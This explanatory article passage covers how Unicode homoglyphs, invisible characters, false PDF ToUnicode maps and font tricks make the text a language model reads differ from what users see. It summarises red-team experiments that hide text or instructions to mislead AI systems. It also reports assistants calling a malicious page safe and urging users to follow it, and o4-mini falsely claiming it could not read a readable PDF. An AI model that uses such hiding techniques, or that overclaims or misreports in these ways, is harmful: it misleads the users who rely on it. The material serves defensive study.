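# Why language models often fail to notice altered characters in text

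## What a language model receives when it is given text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People use such models to summarise contracts, answer questions about reports and correct drafts. The model usually works on the same text that users see on the screen, as they tend to assume, but the two can differ because computers store text as numbers and display it as shapes. A Cyrillic letter can replace a Latin letter of the same shape, a font can display a different word from the one stored in the file, and a program can drop a pair of letters when it extracts text from a PDF. Language models often work on such text without mentioning the alteration.

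Some alterations are deliberate, as when a spammer wants to get a word past a filter or the drafter of a contract wants a search to miss a clause. Many others are accidents caused by keyboards, fonts and file conversion. A model can notice an alteration only if it reaches the model, and text is converted several times before it does.

### From the page to the model

A glyph is the shape that a font draws on a screen or a sheet of paper. The computer stores each character as a number. Unicode, the standard that almost all current software uses for text, assigns each character a number called a code point. Code points are conventionally written in hexadecimal (base sixteen) after "U+", so Latin small "a" is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, Unicode fixes the codes but leaves the shapes to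 font makers.

Glyphs and code points do not match one to one. A font may draw "f" followed by "i" as two glyphs or as one joined glyph, called a ligature, and the file can hold the same two code points in both cases. Some ligatures also have their own code point (the one for "fi" is U+FB01), so two files that look alike may differ in length. Different characters can also share one shape. In most fonts, Latin "o", Cyrillic "о" and Greek omicron are hard or impossible to tell apart. The Unicode Consortium kept them as three characters because they belong to three scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Such look-alikes are permanent because the standard never removes or reassigns a character's code point.

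To save or send a code point, software turns it into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual scheme on the internet, uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters and two, three or four bytes for everything else. Latin "a" becomes the single byte 61 (in hexadecimal), while Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), which a reader cannot tell apart from it, becomes the two bytes D0 B0.

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than one byte at a time. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and passes the model one number for each. Most tokenisers form tokens by byte-pair encoding, which merges sequences of bytes that occur often in ordinary text. According to the documentation for OpenAI's tokeniser, *tiktoken*, "encoding" is often split into "encod" and "ing". On average, a token covers about four bytes.

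A token's number is a label that does not show how the token is spelled. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the illustrative numbers 2266 for "red" in the middle of a sentence and 7738 for "Red" at the start of one. These numbers do not indicate that the two forms share letters, so a model has to learn such facts in training. However, OpenAI describes byte-pair encoding, the method of conversion, as reversible and lossless, so software can turn the tokens back into exactly the original characters. A Cyrillic letter substituted for a Latin one therefore changes the tokens, but the model receives the change only as different numbers.

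A tokeniser needs a plain sequence of characters. A .txt file contains little else, but a PDF, a Word document or a web page mixes its characters with instructions about fonts, positions and colours, so a program must first extract the text. The extracted characters are called the text layer. In a PDF, the program often extracts them using a ToUnicode map, a table that translates the font's internal codes into Unicode, whereas the display uses the font's drawings of the characters. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, stress that the PDF standard does not require the map and the drawings to match. They add that people who upload a document do not normally see the extracted text.

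A vision-language model can also receive a page as an image, which contains pixels rather than code points. Anthropic's *Vision*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and takes 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. At that resolution, a patch is about as wide as three letters of ten-point type. The standard tier allows 1,568 patches per image, so the system shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels before the model receives it. Models on the high-resolution tier allow 4,784 patches and receive the scan at full size. Anthropic warns that shrinking can make text less legible, and small differences in shape are presumably among the first details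 to become unclear.

A model often receives a document as both text and images. When a user sends a PDF through OpenAI's programming interface to a model with vision, the system supplies the extracted text and images of the pages, according to OpenAI's *File inputs*. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement for Claude, and Google's *Document understanding* describes it for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI extracts only text from Word documents and web files, and Google notes that its models cannot interpret how such files look when displayed. The same contract can therefore reach a model as text and page images if it is saved as a PDF, but only as text if it is saved as a Word file.

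### Kinds of alteration

It helps to sort alterations by which of these levels they disturb.

Some alterations change a text's code points but not its appearance, usually by using homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort collections of text, takes its definition from the linguists Moran and Cysouw, who define homoglyphs as glyphs that look the same, or very similar, but have different code points. In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, the developer paultendo gives the example of a contract clause, "The seller assumes all liability for damages", in which Cyrillic "а" replaces several of the Latin ones. Sometimes a whole word can be replaced. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "scope", which can be written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. The Consortium publishes a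 list of look-alikes for software to check against, which has about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

Adding an invisible character also changes the text without changing how it looks. Such a character is stored in the file as a code point but draws nothing. For example, inserting a zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, into "liability" makes the word one code point longer but leaves its appearance the same. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table). It found 130 that neither drew anything nor disturbed the layout, but cautions that some of these may still show up in other programs. Several languages need invisible characters, so their presence is not a sure sign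 of tampering. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one, because the character changes how its neighbours join.

Other alterations make the text layer differ from what the page displays. In an example from Liu and Ming, a PDF contains the code 52, which the font draws as "R". Someone edits the ToUnicode map so that 52 stands for "A". The page still displays "R", but the extractor now returns "A". Because this is the ordinary Latin capital, U+0041, a search for unusual characters would miss it. A failed conversion can accidentally cause the same kind of mismatch. For example, a page may show "office" while the text layer contains "oce" because the extractor could not resolve the ligature. White letters on a white background also make the text layer differ from the visible page. Unlike zero-width characters, they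 are ordinary characters in the text layer, and only their colour hides them from a reader.

Some changes are visible to anyone, such as "form" typed for "from". Both are dictionary words made of ordinary letters, so only the rest of the sentence shows that something is wrong. A misspelling such as "teh" is easier to catch because it is not a word.

The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on the font. A capital "I" in place of a small "l" is easy to see in some typefaces and almost undetectable in others, so the table below describes the typical case.

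| Alteration | What reaches a person looking at the page | What reaches a model reading the text layer | What reaches a model reading an image of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph: Cyrillic "а" in "damages" | The usual shape, or a very slight difference | A different code point, and so different bytes and tokens | The usual shape, or a very slight difference |
| Invisible character inside "liability" | Nothing, in most programs | An extra code point | Nothing |
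| Page and text layer disagree: "R" displayed, "A" extracted | "R" | "A" | "R" |
| Visible change: "form" for "from" | The wrong word | The wrong word, in ordinary tokens | The wrong word |

In principle, a model that reads the text layer is better able than a person to detect homoglyphs and invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium observes that a machine can easily distinguish two different sequences of characters, however alike they look. This is true of a program that compares code points, but it may not be true of a language model, which works on tokens and has learned what they mean from examples.

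The mismatch between "R" and "A" is different, because it doesn't appear in any single column. A person sees only the "R", as does a model that reads the image, while a model that reads the text layer receives only the "A". Unless the letter turns the word into nonsense, each of them has a consistent text and no reason to suspect a change. Only a reader with both versions can find the mismatch, by comparing them. A model that receives a PDF as both text and images has both versions, though it may not compare them.

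The table also applies only if the characters of the text layer arrive unchanged. An application may clean the text before passing it to the model, for instance by deleting invisible characters. The model then receives an ordinary word and cannot recover what the cleaning removed.

### What "noticing" can mean

Suppose a model receives the clause about the seller's liability with the Cyrillic letters still in it, and a user asks who pays for damages. If the model answers that the seller does, it has interpreted the altered text as if nobody had altered it, which is an example of reading through. The answer shows that the alteration did not obscure the meaning, but it does not show whether the model detected the odd letters. A person can similarly read a page with a misprint and be unable to say afterwards whether there was one.

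The user might instead ask whether the clause contains any non-Latin letters. A correct answer to such a question is prompted detection. The wording matters because "Is there a Cyrillic letter in the third word?" includes the type of letter and its location, while "Is anything unusual about this text?" includes neither, and a model may answer one correctly but not the other. A yes alone is weak evidence, since a model that always answers yes would appear to detect every alteration. Anyone measuring prompted detection therefore has to ask the same question about unaltered text and count the false alarms, or ask the model to point to the character and name it.

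Reporting an alteration unprompted is a further step. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a contract, and the model might supply one and add that several letters in the liability clause are Cyrillic. To do this, the model has to register the alteration and also treat it as worth mentioning in an answer about something else. If it gives a sound summary without mentioning the Cyrillic letters, the result is silent correction.

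Silent correction is often what the user wants. Few people who ask for a translation of a hasty e-mail want to be told about each "form" that should have been "from". In a contract, silent correction can do harm, because the summary is right but the document still contains the altered characters. A search for "liability" will miss the altered word, as paultendo points out, and a person who copies the clause into another document copies the Cyrillic letters too. A screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind users, may not pronounce the word properly.

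The everyday word "notice" covers all three abilities, so a complaint that a model "did not notice" an alteration can describe different failures. The extractor may have dropped the evidence before the model received anything. The evidence may have reached the model as tokens or pixels from which it cannot identify the character. Or the model may be able to identify the character when asked, but leave it out because the task was to summarise. All three failures produce an answer that does not mention the alteration, but they need different remedies. A better instruction could help in the last case but not in the first, which requires a change to the extraction software. For each kind of alteration, it therefore matters at which step between the file and the answer the evidence is lost, or is present but unused.

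## How text is extracted from PDF, Word and web files

Extraction is the first step that can remove evidence of an alteration, and the risk depends on the file format. A Word document or web page stores text as Unicode characters, which an extractor can mostly just copy. A PDF usually stores numbers that refer to drawings in a font, so an extractor has to work out which characters the drawings represent.

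### How a PDF stores and returns text

When someone saves a document as a PDF, the software replaces the text with font codes, which are numbers whose meaning depends on the font. A renderer displays the page by looking up each code in the font and drawing the glyph it finds there. When someone searches or copies the page, an extractor instead looks up the same codes in the ToUnicode map and returns the characters listed there.

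*Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of the PDF standard, gives an example in which each code is the number of a glyph. The map assigns codes 0000 to 005E (in hexadecimal) to the characters from the space, U+0020, to the tilde, U+007E. It assigns the next three codes to sequences of letters: 005F to "ff", 0060 to "fi" and 0061 to "ffl". In that font, the word "first" can take four codes: 0060, 0052, 0053 and 0054. The renderer draws four glyphs, the first a joined "fi". The extractor maps 0060 to two letters and each of the other codes to one, so it returns the five characters of "first". Without the map, the page would look the same, but the extractor could not determine the characters from the codes.

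The codes are often arbitrary because PDF software is designed to keep files small. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode in PDF Documents*, a guide for developers, explains that most programs store only the glyphs a document uses. This can reduce a Chinese, Japanese or Korean font from 10–20 megabytes to about 50 kilobytes. The remaining glyphs get new numbers, which may not correspond to any standard encoding.

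The map is important for extraction, but it is optional. *Text*, a PDF Association list of corrections to version 2.0 of the standard, still marked it as optional when the list was last modified in August 2025. If a font has no map, an extractor can look for other clues. Some fonts use a standard encoding or give their glyphs standard names, which the extractor can look up in a published list. Some East Asian fonts use standard numbered collections of characters. If every method fails, the standard states that "there is no way to determine what the character code represents" and lets the program return any character.

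The standard ranks these methods and puts the ToUnicode map first. If a font gave a glyph the standard name for "R" but the map listed the same code as "A", an extractor that follows the ranking would return "A" without checking the name. Evidence of the mismatch would remain in the file but be missing from the extracted text. A PDF can also specify a passage's text directly in an entry called ActualText, and that text can also differ from what appears on the page. Tagged PDFs, which carry structural labels for purposes such as accessibility, must provide at least one way to convert codes to Unicode, but this rule does not ensure that the resulting characters match the ones drawn on the page.

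A software bug can produce a wrong map. awkawk (2009), in *Incorrect ToUnicode table mapping for ligatures in PDF*, reported that the word processor OpenOffice Writer exported wrong maps for documents in the Calibri font. Calibri draws "ti" as a ligature, but the exported map listed only "t" for it. The page displayed "description", but anyone who copied the word got "descripton", and screen readers received the same error. A developer traced the bug to a function that could not yet list several characters for one glyph. The project fixed it in June 2010, but the fix could not repair existing PDFs.

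### What can happen to a ligature

Ligatures cause many extraction errors because one drawing stands for several letters. *CMaps*, part of the documentation for the Python PDF library pypdf, shows a map with a single entry, from code 1B to U+FB00, the code point for the "ff" ligature as one character. The map in the PDF standard's example instead lists two separate letters for its "ff" ligature. Both maps describe the drawing correctly, but an extractor that follows the first returns "effort" as five characters, while one that follows the second returns six.

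The same page in the pypdf example contains the string "mis\034ts", where "\034" stands for code 28. The word is presumably "misfits", with code 28 for the "fi" ligature. The map has no entry for that code, so an extractor fails unless it can identify the character another way, such as by the glyph's name.

For most users, the best result is for the extractor to return a ligature as separate letters. Apryse's extractor does this by default, according to *Pdf text/positioning extraction issue. Why is GetNumGlyphs != GetStringLen*, an exchange on the software company's support forum. For "Confidential", it returns more characters than the page has glyphs, because "fi" is one glyph but two letters. A search for the word then works, and the extracted text doesn't show that the page used a ligature.

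Other extractors keep the ligature as one character. A LibreOffice user who opened a PDF found that the spellchecker marked "first", "office", "flashing" and "findings" as errors but accepted other words with an "f". Another user explained that the marked words contained the ligature characters U+FB01, U+FB02 and U+FB03, so the spellchecker was right. Keeping the ligature preserves more evidence than splitting it into separate letters, but that evidence only shows how someone typeset the page.

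This outcome is possible for very few ligatures. The Unicode Consortium lists seven for Latin letters, from U+FB00 to U+FB06, and the "ti" in Calibri is not one of them. According to the Consortium's *Ligatures, Digraphs, Presentation Forms vs. Plain Text*, these exist for compatibility with older character sets, and it will never add more. Some fonts have hundreds of ligatures, and for most of them a map has to list the individual letters. In an example from IDRsolutions, a maker of PDF software, one code stands for "ft".

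An extractor can also return the wrong symbol. On the forum of Prince, a program that turns web pages into PDFs, a customer reported that converting a PDF back into a web page with pdf2htmlEX turned "fling, fish, and affinity" into "$ing, #sh, and a%nity". "#", "$" and "%" have consecutive code points, U+0023 to U+0025, which suggests that the converter treated the font's internal numbers for "fi", "fl" and "ffi" as character codes.

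Sometimes the ligature becomes a null character, U+0000, which is usually invisible. Sensible, a company that sells document extraction, gives the example of "fire suppression systems", where a null replaces the "fi" even though the page looks fine. If a later program deletes the null, the text becomes "re suppression systems".

The ligature can also disappear. Fischer reported in *TeX-created ligatures and umlauts are not recognised* that version 1.5 of PDFBox, a widely used extraction library, extracted "official" as "ocial", "first" as "rst" and "fields" as "elds" from a document made with the typesetting system TeX. It extracted "effort" as "e ort", with a space in place of the ligature. Version 1.4 had extracted all four words correctly. The maintainers closed the report as "Not A Problem".

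Results can differ even within one version of a program. In *feat/Understand and correctly parse ligatures*, jocubeit described a document parser with two modes. The fast mode replaced the "fi" in "specification" with a null character, while the high-resolution mode dropped the ligature, turning "verifies" into "veries". The text a language model receives from a PDF therefore depends on the extractor, its version and its settings. If two chatbots give different answers about the same contract, the cause may be the extraction software rather than the models.

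Most of these errors leave a string that is not a word, which gives the model a clue, but some leave a different real word. Losing the "fl" turns "flour" into "our", "flash" into "ash" and "flask" into "ask". Then only the rest of the sentence can show that letters are missing.

### Word documents and web pages

A Word document stores its text as Unicode characters and names the font for displaying them, which may be embedded in the file. To draw a character, Word looks it up in the font's cmap, which Microsoft's OpenType specification defines as a table that maps character codes to default glyphs. A PDF's ToUnicode map works in the opposite direction, from font codes to characters. (It is stored in a kind of file called a CMap, which is different from a font's cmap.)

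Word and web files already contain the characters, so an extractor does not need the font's cmap, the table that assigns a drawing to each character. This avoids most of the errors that affect PDFs, but the extracted text can differ from what the document displays. If the cmap assigns the drawing of an "R" to the character "A", the document displays "R" and the extractor returns "A". Researchers have deliberately built documents with such mismatches.

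Symbol fonts unintentionally produce a similar mismatch. Font makers created them for ornaments and signs that Unicode lacked. According to Microsoft, these fonts typically place their symbols from F020 upwards, in a range that Unicode reserves for private use, where code points have no agreed meaning. Some older programs instead stored the symbols under ordinary one-byte codes. After an extractor discards the font's name, the model may receive a symbol as an unexplained private code or an unrelated letter.

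A web page works in much the same way. Its source contains the text and tags that describe its structure, and the browser applies a font, which it may download from the site. A program that reads the source without displaying the page gets the characters but not their shapes. An author can also write a character as a numeric reference, such as `&#x430;` for Cyrillic "а". A browser or text extractor converts the reference into the Cyrillic letter, but a model that receives the raw source gets the reference itself, which can make the alteration easier to find.

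### Fonts that draw several letters as one

A font's character table, the cmap, assigns each character a single default glyph, so it cannot describe a ligature. OpenType fonts have a second table, called GSUB, with rules for replacing glyphs after the lookup. To draw "office", a program first uses the cmap to find six glyphs, one for each letter. If the font has a ligature rule for "ffi", the program then replaces those three letters' glyphs with one and draws four glyphs in total. Microsoft explains that a font must list the "ffl" rule before the "ff" rule if "ffl" is to take priority.

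Word processors and web browsers apply ligature rules when they display text, so a Word or web file still contains all six letters of "office". Software that saves the document as a PDF applies the rules first and usually stores the ligature's code. This is why missing ligatures are mainly a problem in PDFs.

The rules are usually harmless. Programming fonts such as Fira Code draw some character sequences as a single sign, such as "≠" for "!=". According to UnicodeFYI, this does not affect searching or copying, because the stored characters stay the same. But a programmer who asks a model about the "≠" on the screen is asking about a character that isn't in the file.

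The rules also make fonts hard to check. A program might test an embedded font by drawing each letter by itself and comparing the result with the expected shape. Microsoft mentions a font with an "etc" ligature. Its "e", "t" and "c" would each pass the test, because the ligature appears only when the three letters come together. The rule can point to any glyph in the font, so a font could pass this test and still display a familiar sequence of letters as something else.

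Testing combinations of letters quickly becomes impractical. A program can test the 26 lower-case letters one at a time with 26 drawings, but they form 26³ = 17,576 sequences of three. Even testing all of these would miss rules for longer sequences, and could miss contextual rules, which replace a glyph only when certain others come before or after it. Arabic fonts need such rules because a letter's shape depends on its position in the word. The result of one rule can also trigger another. A reliable check has to lay out the document's actual text with all the rules applied, then compare the result with the stored characters.

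### What clean-up removes

Many systems clean the extracted text before passing it on. One common method is Unicode normalisation, which replaces characters with standard equivalents. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), the part of the Unicode standard that defines the method, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents represent the same character and should always look the same. For example, "Ç" can be one code point or a "C" followed by a combining cedilla. Compatibility equivalents represent the same character or sequence but may look different, such as the "fi" ligature and the letters "f" and "i".

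Unicode's NFC form replaces only canonical equivalents. It splits characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and then recombines the parts where it can. NFKC follows the same procedure but also splits compatibility characters, which it does not recombine. Once NFKC has turned a ligature into "f" and "i", nothing in the text shows that the ligature existed.

| Text before normalisation | After NFC | After NFKC |
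|---|---|---|
| "C" and a combining cedilla | "Ç" as one code point | "Ç" as one code point |
| Ohm sign, U+2126 | Greek capital omega, U+03A9 | Greek capital omega, U+03A9 |
| "fi" ligature, U+FB01 | Unchanged | "f" and "i" |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 |
| Long "ſ", U+017F | Unchanged | "s" |
| Cyrillic "а", U+0430 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width non-joiner, U+200C | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Latin "A" extracted where the page displays "R" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

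Cyrillic "а" survives both forms because it is a separate letter, not a variant of Latin "a". paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* explains that NFKC deals with what a character means, whereas a check for look-alikes deals with its appearance. For example, long "ſ" resembles "f", but NFKC turns it into "s". In an earlier count, paultendo examined some 1,400 characters that the Unicode Consortium lists as resembling a Latin letter or digit. NFKC converted 766 into ordinary characters and another 31 into a different letter or digit from the one they resemble. It left 605 unchanged. A system that relies on NFKC to remove homoglyphs would therefore miss a large share of them, including the Cyrillic letters in the liability clause.

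NFKC can also destroy information in text that isn't deceptive. For example, it changes 2⁵ to 25, which turns thirty-two into twenty-five. Whistler warns that programs must not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names.

Some clean-up software goes beyond normalisation. *Module text_normalizer*, the documentation for a tool that cleans text from PDFs, describes a function that splits ligatures, deletes zero-width characters, removes soft hyphens (which mark where a word may break), collapses repeated spaces and applies NFC. A fuller version also replaces curly quotation marks and dashes with plain ones. Such a tool would remove a zero-width non-joiner from "liability" but leave a Cyrillic "а" in "damages". Removing non-joiners would also damage correct Persian text, for instance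 by changing "a letter" to "names of".

Other libraries leave this work to their users. pypdf's *Post-Processing of Text Extraction* treats replacing ligatures as outside the library's scope but offers a short recipe for it. The recipe replaces the ligature of long "ſ" and "t" with "ft", which it resembles, although the character stands for "st" and NFKC converts it to that. If an old book prints "first" with this ligature, the recipe would change the word to "firft", an error that was not in the extracted text.

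### What no model can recover

If an extractor or clean-up tool discards a difference between two documents, a model that reads only the resulting text cannot detect it, however capable the model or pointed the question. For instance, one PDF may display "R" but have a faulty character map that lists it as "A", while another displays "A" and has a correct map. If the rest of their text is the same, the model receives the same tokens for both, so its answer cannot depend on which PDF the user uploaded.

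In other cases, the extracted text shows that something is wrong but not why. A model that receives "#sh" in a sentence about rivers can probably infer "fish", but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the page displays "fish" or the author typed "#sh". For that, it needs the page image or access to the PDF's fonts and character maps.

It is also hard to tell accident from deceit. An odd character is evidence of deceit only to the extent that deceit produces it more often than accident does, and a trivial difference between files can cause an accident. The Prince customer had two web pages that were identical except for one extra paragraph. Prince converted both to PDF without any problem. When the customer converted them back, pdf2htmlEX rejected the shorter one's ToUnicode map as invalid, and many characters were missing from the result. The longer one's text came through, except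 for its ligatures. UnicodeFYI notes that text extracted from Arabic or Hebrew documents may even come out backwards if the software stored the glyphs in the order they appear on the page.

A ligature character, a null or a missing "fi" in text from a PDF therefore most likely comes from typesetting and extraction. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word is more suspicious, because extraction does not normally introduce one, but it can still be a typing error. On the standard Russian keyboard, Cyrillic "с" shares a key with Latin "c", so someone who switches between the two layouts can easily type the wrong one. Cyrillic "а" shares a key with Latin "f", so the same mistake is unlikely to explain the altered letters in "damages".

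## Experiments with documents that display one text and store another

In 2025 and 2026, several groups built documents that display one text and store another, then gave them to AI systems. Some use an altered font or a false ToUnicode map, while others contain extra text that a reader cannot see. In both cases, a system that works only from the extracted text answers questions about text its user has not seen.

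The stored text can be gibberish, fluent prose with a different meaning, or a mixture of the two. The difference matters because gibberish gives a system a reason to look at the page as displayed.

### Garbled and replaced text in a contract

Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026) compares all three cases. Tritium, which makes document software for lawyers, ran the tests in May 2026 with LegalQuants, a legal technology group. The team altered contracts in three ways and saved each version as a Word file and a PDF. A font embedded in each file made every version look normal on the page.

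One version garbled the whole contract, so the stored text consisted of code points with no agreed meaning. An early attempt always replaced each letter with the same substitute. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recovered the text in two ways. (An agent lets a model open files and run programs as well as answer.) It solved the substitutions as a simple cipher, and it also found the original letters' names, which the team had left in the font file. After the team blocked both methods, leading models in agents still recovered the contract by displaying it and applying optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into characters. Many free chatbots could not summarise the contract and invented its contents instead, and one named "Google, Inc." as a party.

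In another version, the team garbled only the part of a non-disclosure agreement that extended the duty of confidentiality to "successors and assigns", meaning anyone who later takes over a party's business or rights. They then asked whether anything in the document extended the duty this way. Some systems, particularly inexpensive ones, answered wrongly when given the Word file.

In the last version, the page displayed "Maryland" as the state whose law governed the agreement, but the file stored "Delaware". Every platform the team tested reported Delaware from the Word file, and most did so from the PDF.

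The best systems therefore overcame the largest alteration, but all of them failed on a change to a single word. Tritium attributes this to agents being "somewhat lazy". The team suspects that the software around a model accepts a readable text layer because displaying the document and running OCR costs more, and that this happens more often with long documents.

That would account for all three results. An agent can't answer any questions from fully garbled text, so it has to look elsewhere. It can still answer most questions from a partly garbled contract, and the unreadable part could pass for a conversion error. "Delaware" gives no sign of a problem, because it is a real state in a sentence that makes sense.

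The explanation is plausible, but the tests do not establish it. Tritium publishes no success rates and does not list the platforms, so it is unclear how many "all" covers. The wrong answers about successors also have a simpler explanation, which is that a system unable to read the clause would naturally answer "no" from the rest of the contract. A better test would garble a growing share of one contract and record the share at which each agent first displayed the page.

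piker (2026), in *Noroboto*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, gave a looser summary of the work as one of its developers: most leading models failed to notice the alteration, which had taken a day or two to program with AI's help. Other users questioned its practical value. One argued that a party who used such a font would commit fraudulent misrepresentation. piker replied that this was an open question in every jurisdiction, and that a court might have little sympathy for someone who signed a contract after reading only a model's account of it.

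The LegalQuants team then turned to PDFs. *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, by van der Slikke-Kirillov, describes a page that displays a settlement of $1,400,000 while the text layer gives $400. Some companies use a model to sort documents and decide who must approve them. Such a system could treat this settlement as trivial, and a person who later opened the file would see nothing wrong.

### How PDF services handle a mismatch

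Liu and Ming provide the measurements that the Noroboto tests lack. They studied 25 ways a PDF's page and its extracted text can differ. Three replace the visible text, for example with a false ToUnicode map. Eleven add hidden text, three store the visible words in a misleading order, and eight rely on incomplete font information that extractors interpret differently.

Before testing any model, the researchers ran sample PDFs through 16 PDF programs. Every program returned text that differed from the page in some cases. Adobe Acrobat did so for nine of the 25 mismatches and PDFium, an open-source library, for 22. The false ToUnicode map affected seven of the ten programs that both display and extract text, and all six that only extract it.

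Liu and Ming then submitted PDFs to seven commercial services through their APIs, using models available in March 2026. Each PDF came with an ordinary request for a summary or a fact. In one example, the page displayed the review code "LARK-27", but hidden characters made it "LARK-27XQ9" in the text layer. They repeated each test ten times and counted a service as vulnerable to a mismatch if at least one answer used the stored version. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 of the 25 mismatches, the fewest of any service, and GPT-5.4 to 21, the most.

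The lenient threshold of one success in ten makes little difference here, because 161 of the 169 successful combinations of mismatch, task and service succeeded at least eight times out of ten. Liu and Ming also ran 1,260 controls with the same visible text and no mismatch, and none produced the false claim or answer. They did not count a summary as a success if the model merely warned about hidden text.

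The result depended heavily on how a service prepared the PDF, as the counts for three companies' models show.

| Model and route | Successful mismatches, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, OpenAI's interface | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's interface | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, Microsoft's Azure cloud | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, web chat | 19 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's interface | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Anthropic's interface | 15 each |
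| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Amazon's Bedrock cloud | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web chat | 19 |
| Gemini 3, Google's interface | 12 |
| Gemini 3, web chat, 1 to 80 pages | 0 |
| Gemini 3, web chat, 120 pages | 21 |

The same 15 mismatches succeeded against all three Claude models, which range from a small, cheap one to a much more capable one. Against Gemini 3, the number of successful mismatches rose from zero to 21 when Liu and Ming lengthened the PDF with harmless filler pages. They infer that Google's web chat read shorter PDFs as images and switched to extracted text for the longest one, perhaps to save money. The user saw no sign of the switch.

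Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem. Liu and Ming checked what text Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, passed to the model. Ollama passed on the stored version for 16 mismatches and LM Studio for 17. Neither was vulnerable to false ActualText entries, but only because their extractors ignore them.

Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) had found a similar division in February, when they tested six platforms on PDFs with altered fonts. Most of the platforms that relied on text extraction obtained the wrong text, while those that used OCR were robust. The affected models included multimodal ones, but the ability to process images does not help if the service gives the model only the extracted text, or if the model relies on that text when it also has the page images.

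### When the stored text looks odd

When a replacement is fluent, such as "Delaware", nothing in the text layer shows that the text was altered. Two other experiments gave models obviously abnormal text, and most systems still continued the task.

In *TrapDoc*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2025) wanted to help teachers catch students who give their assignments to a chatbot without reading them. They asked a language model to rewrite the assignment with false details, then inserted pieces of that version, in text of size zero, between fragments of the visible text. A student sees the normal assignment, but software that extracts the text gets pieces of both versions mixed together.

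They tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, on short programming problems. With clean PDFs, GPT-4.1 wrote correct programs for 78.84% of the problems and o4-mini for 80.16%. With the hidden text, the figures fell to 6.88% and 3.17%. When the hidden text instead described an unrelated problem, neither model solved any.

Some hidden text had almost no effect. In one condition, Jin and colleagues negated every sentence of the assignment, so the hidden version was an instruction not to write the program. GPT-4.1 still solved 74.60% of the problems and o4-mini 72.49%. The models apparently disregarded the contradiction and did what the user had asked, which resembles silent correction. In another condition, the hidden text was a statement that the visible paragraph was wrong. GPT-4.1 largely ignored this, but o4-mini often replied that it had no access to the PDF, although the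 file was readable. Jin and colleagues counted 156 such replies.

The effect on summaries of 300 news articles was smaller. The score for GPT-4.1's summaries on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, fell from 87.07 to 85.41. Even an unrelated hidden article lowered the score only to 81.36, so the usable range is narrow and the drop is larger than it looks. The models also reviewed scientific papers, and in a small blind comparison based on one paper, human evaluators noticed that some reviews discussed things the paper did not contain, such as a "Semantic Block detector".

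These scores measure whether the hidden text changed the answer, not whether the model could have pointed out that text. A model asked to write a program may attribute broken sentences to poor text extraction, which is usually the right guess. In TrapDoc, the model had still received the odd text, whereas the text layer in the Maryland test contained nothing odd.

Jin and colleagues had also checked which chatbots could read invisible text in a PDF. The web versions of GPT and Claude read white text and text of size zero, while those of DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok did not. Such findings go out of date quickly and depend on how the model is accessed. In Liu and Ming's tests in March 2026, Google's programming interface made Gemini 3 vulnerable to ten of the 11 kinds of hidden text.

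In the other experiment, the security company LayerX built a web page that looked like a fan site for a video game and invited visitors to find an "easter egg", a hidden extra. A visitor who followed the displayed instructions would have opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the visitor's computer. The page's source contained harmless fan fiction, which visitors could not see, and a string of apparently random characters, which a custom font displayed as the instructions.

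In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants whether a web page that displayed one text and stored another was safe. The assistants included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, in versions that fetched a page's source without fully displaying it. All 11 said the page was safe, and many encouraged the user to follow its instructions. LayerX then asked questions designed to draw attention to the trick, but no assistant detected it.

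The assistants had no practical way to read the instructions, since they had neither the displayed page nor an analysis of the font. But they did have the random-looking string, so they could have answered that part of the page was unreadable and that they could not vouch for it. LayerX similarly recommends that an assistant that cannot display a page avoid calling it safe. The error was partly overconfidence, as the assistants judged the page from an incomplete copy.

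Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) reported the demonstration in March and advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. That works for most malicious pages, but copying the displayed command from the demonstration page would give the random-looking string, so the user would have to retype the command or send a screenshot.

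### Hidden instructions

An altered font can also hide instructions for the model. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used web pages and PDFs that looked harmless but stored instructions to promote a company's slogan or a political view. A test succeeded if the hidden content appeared in the model's answer.

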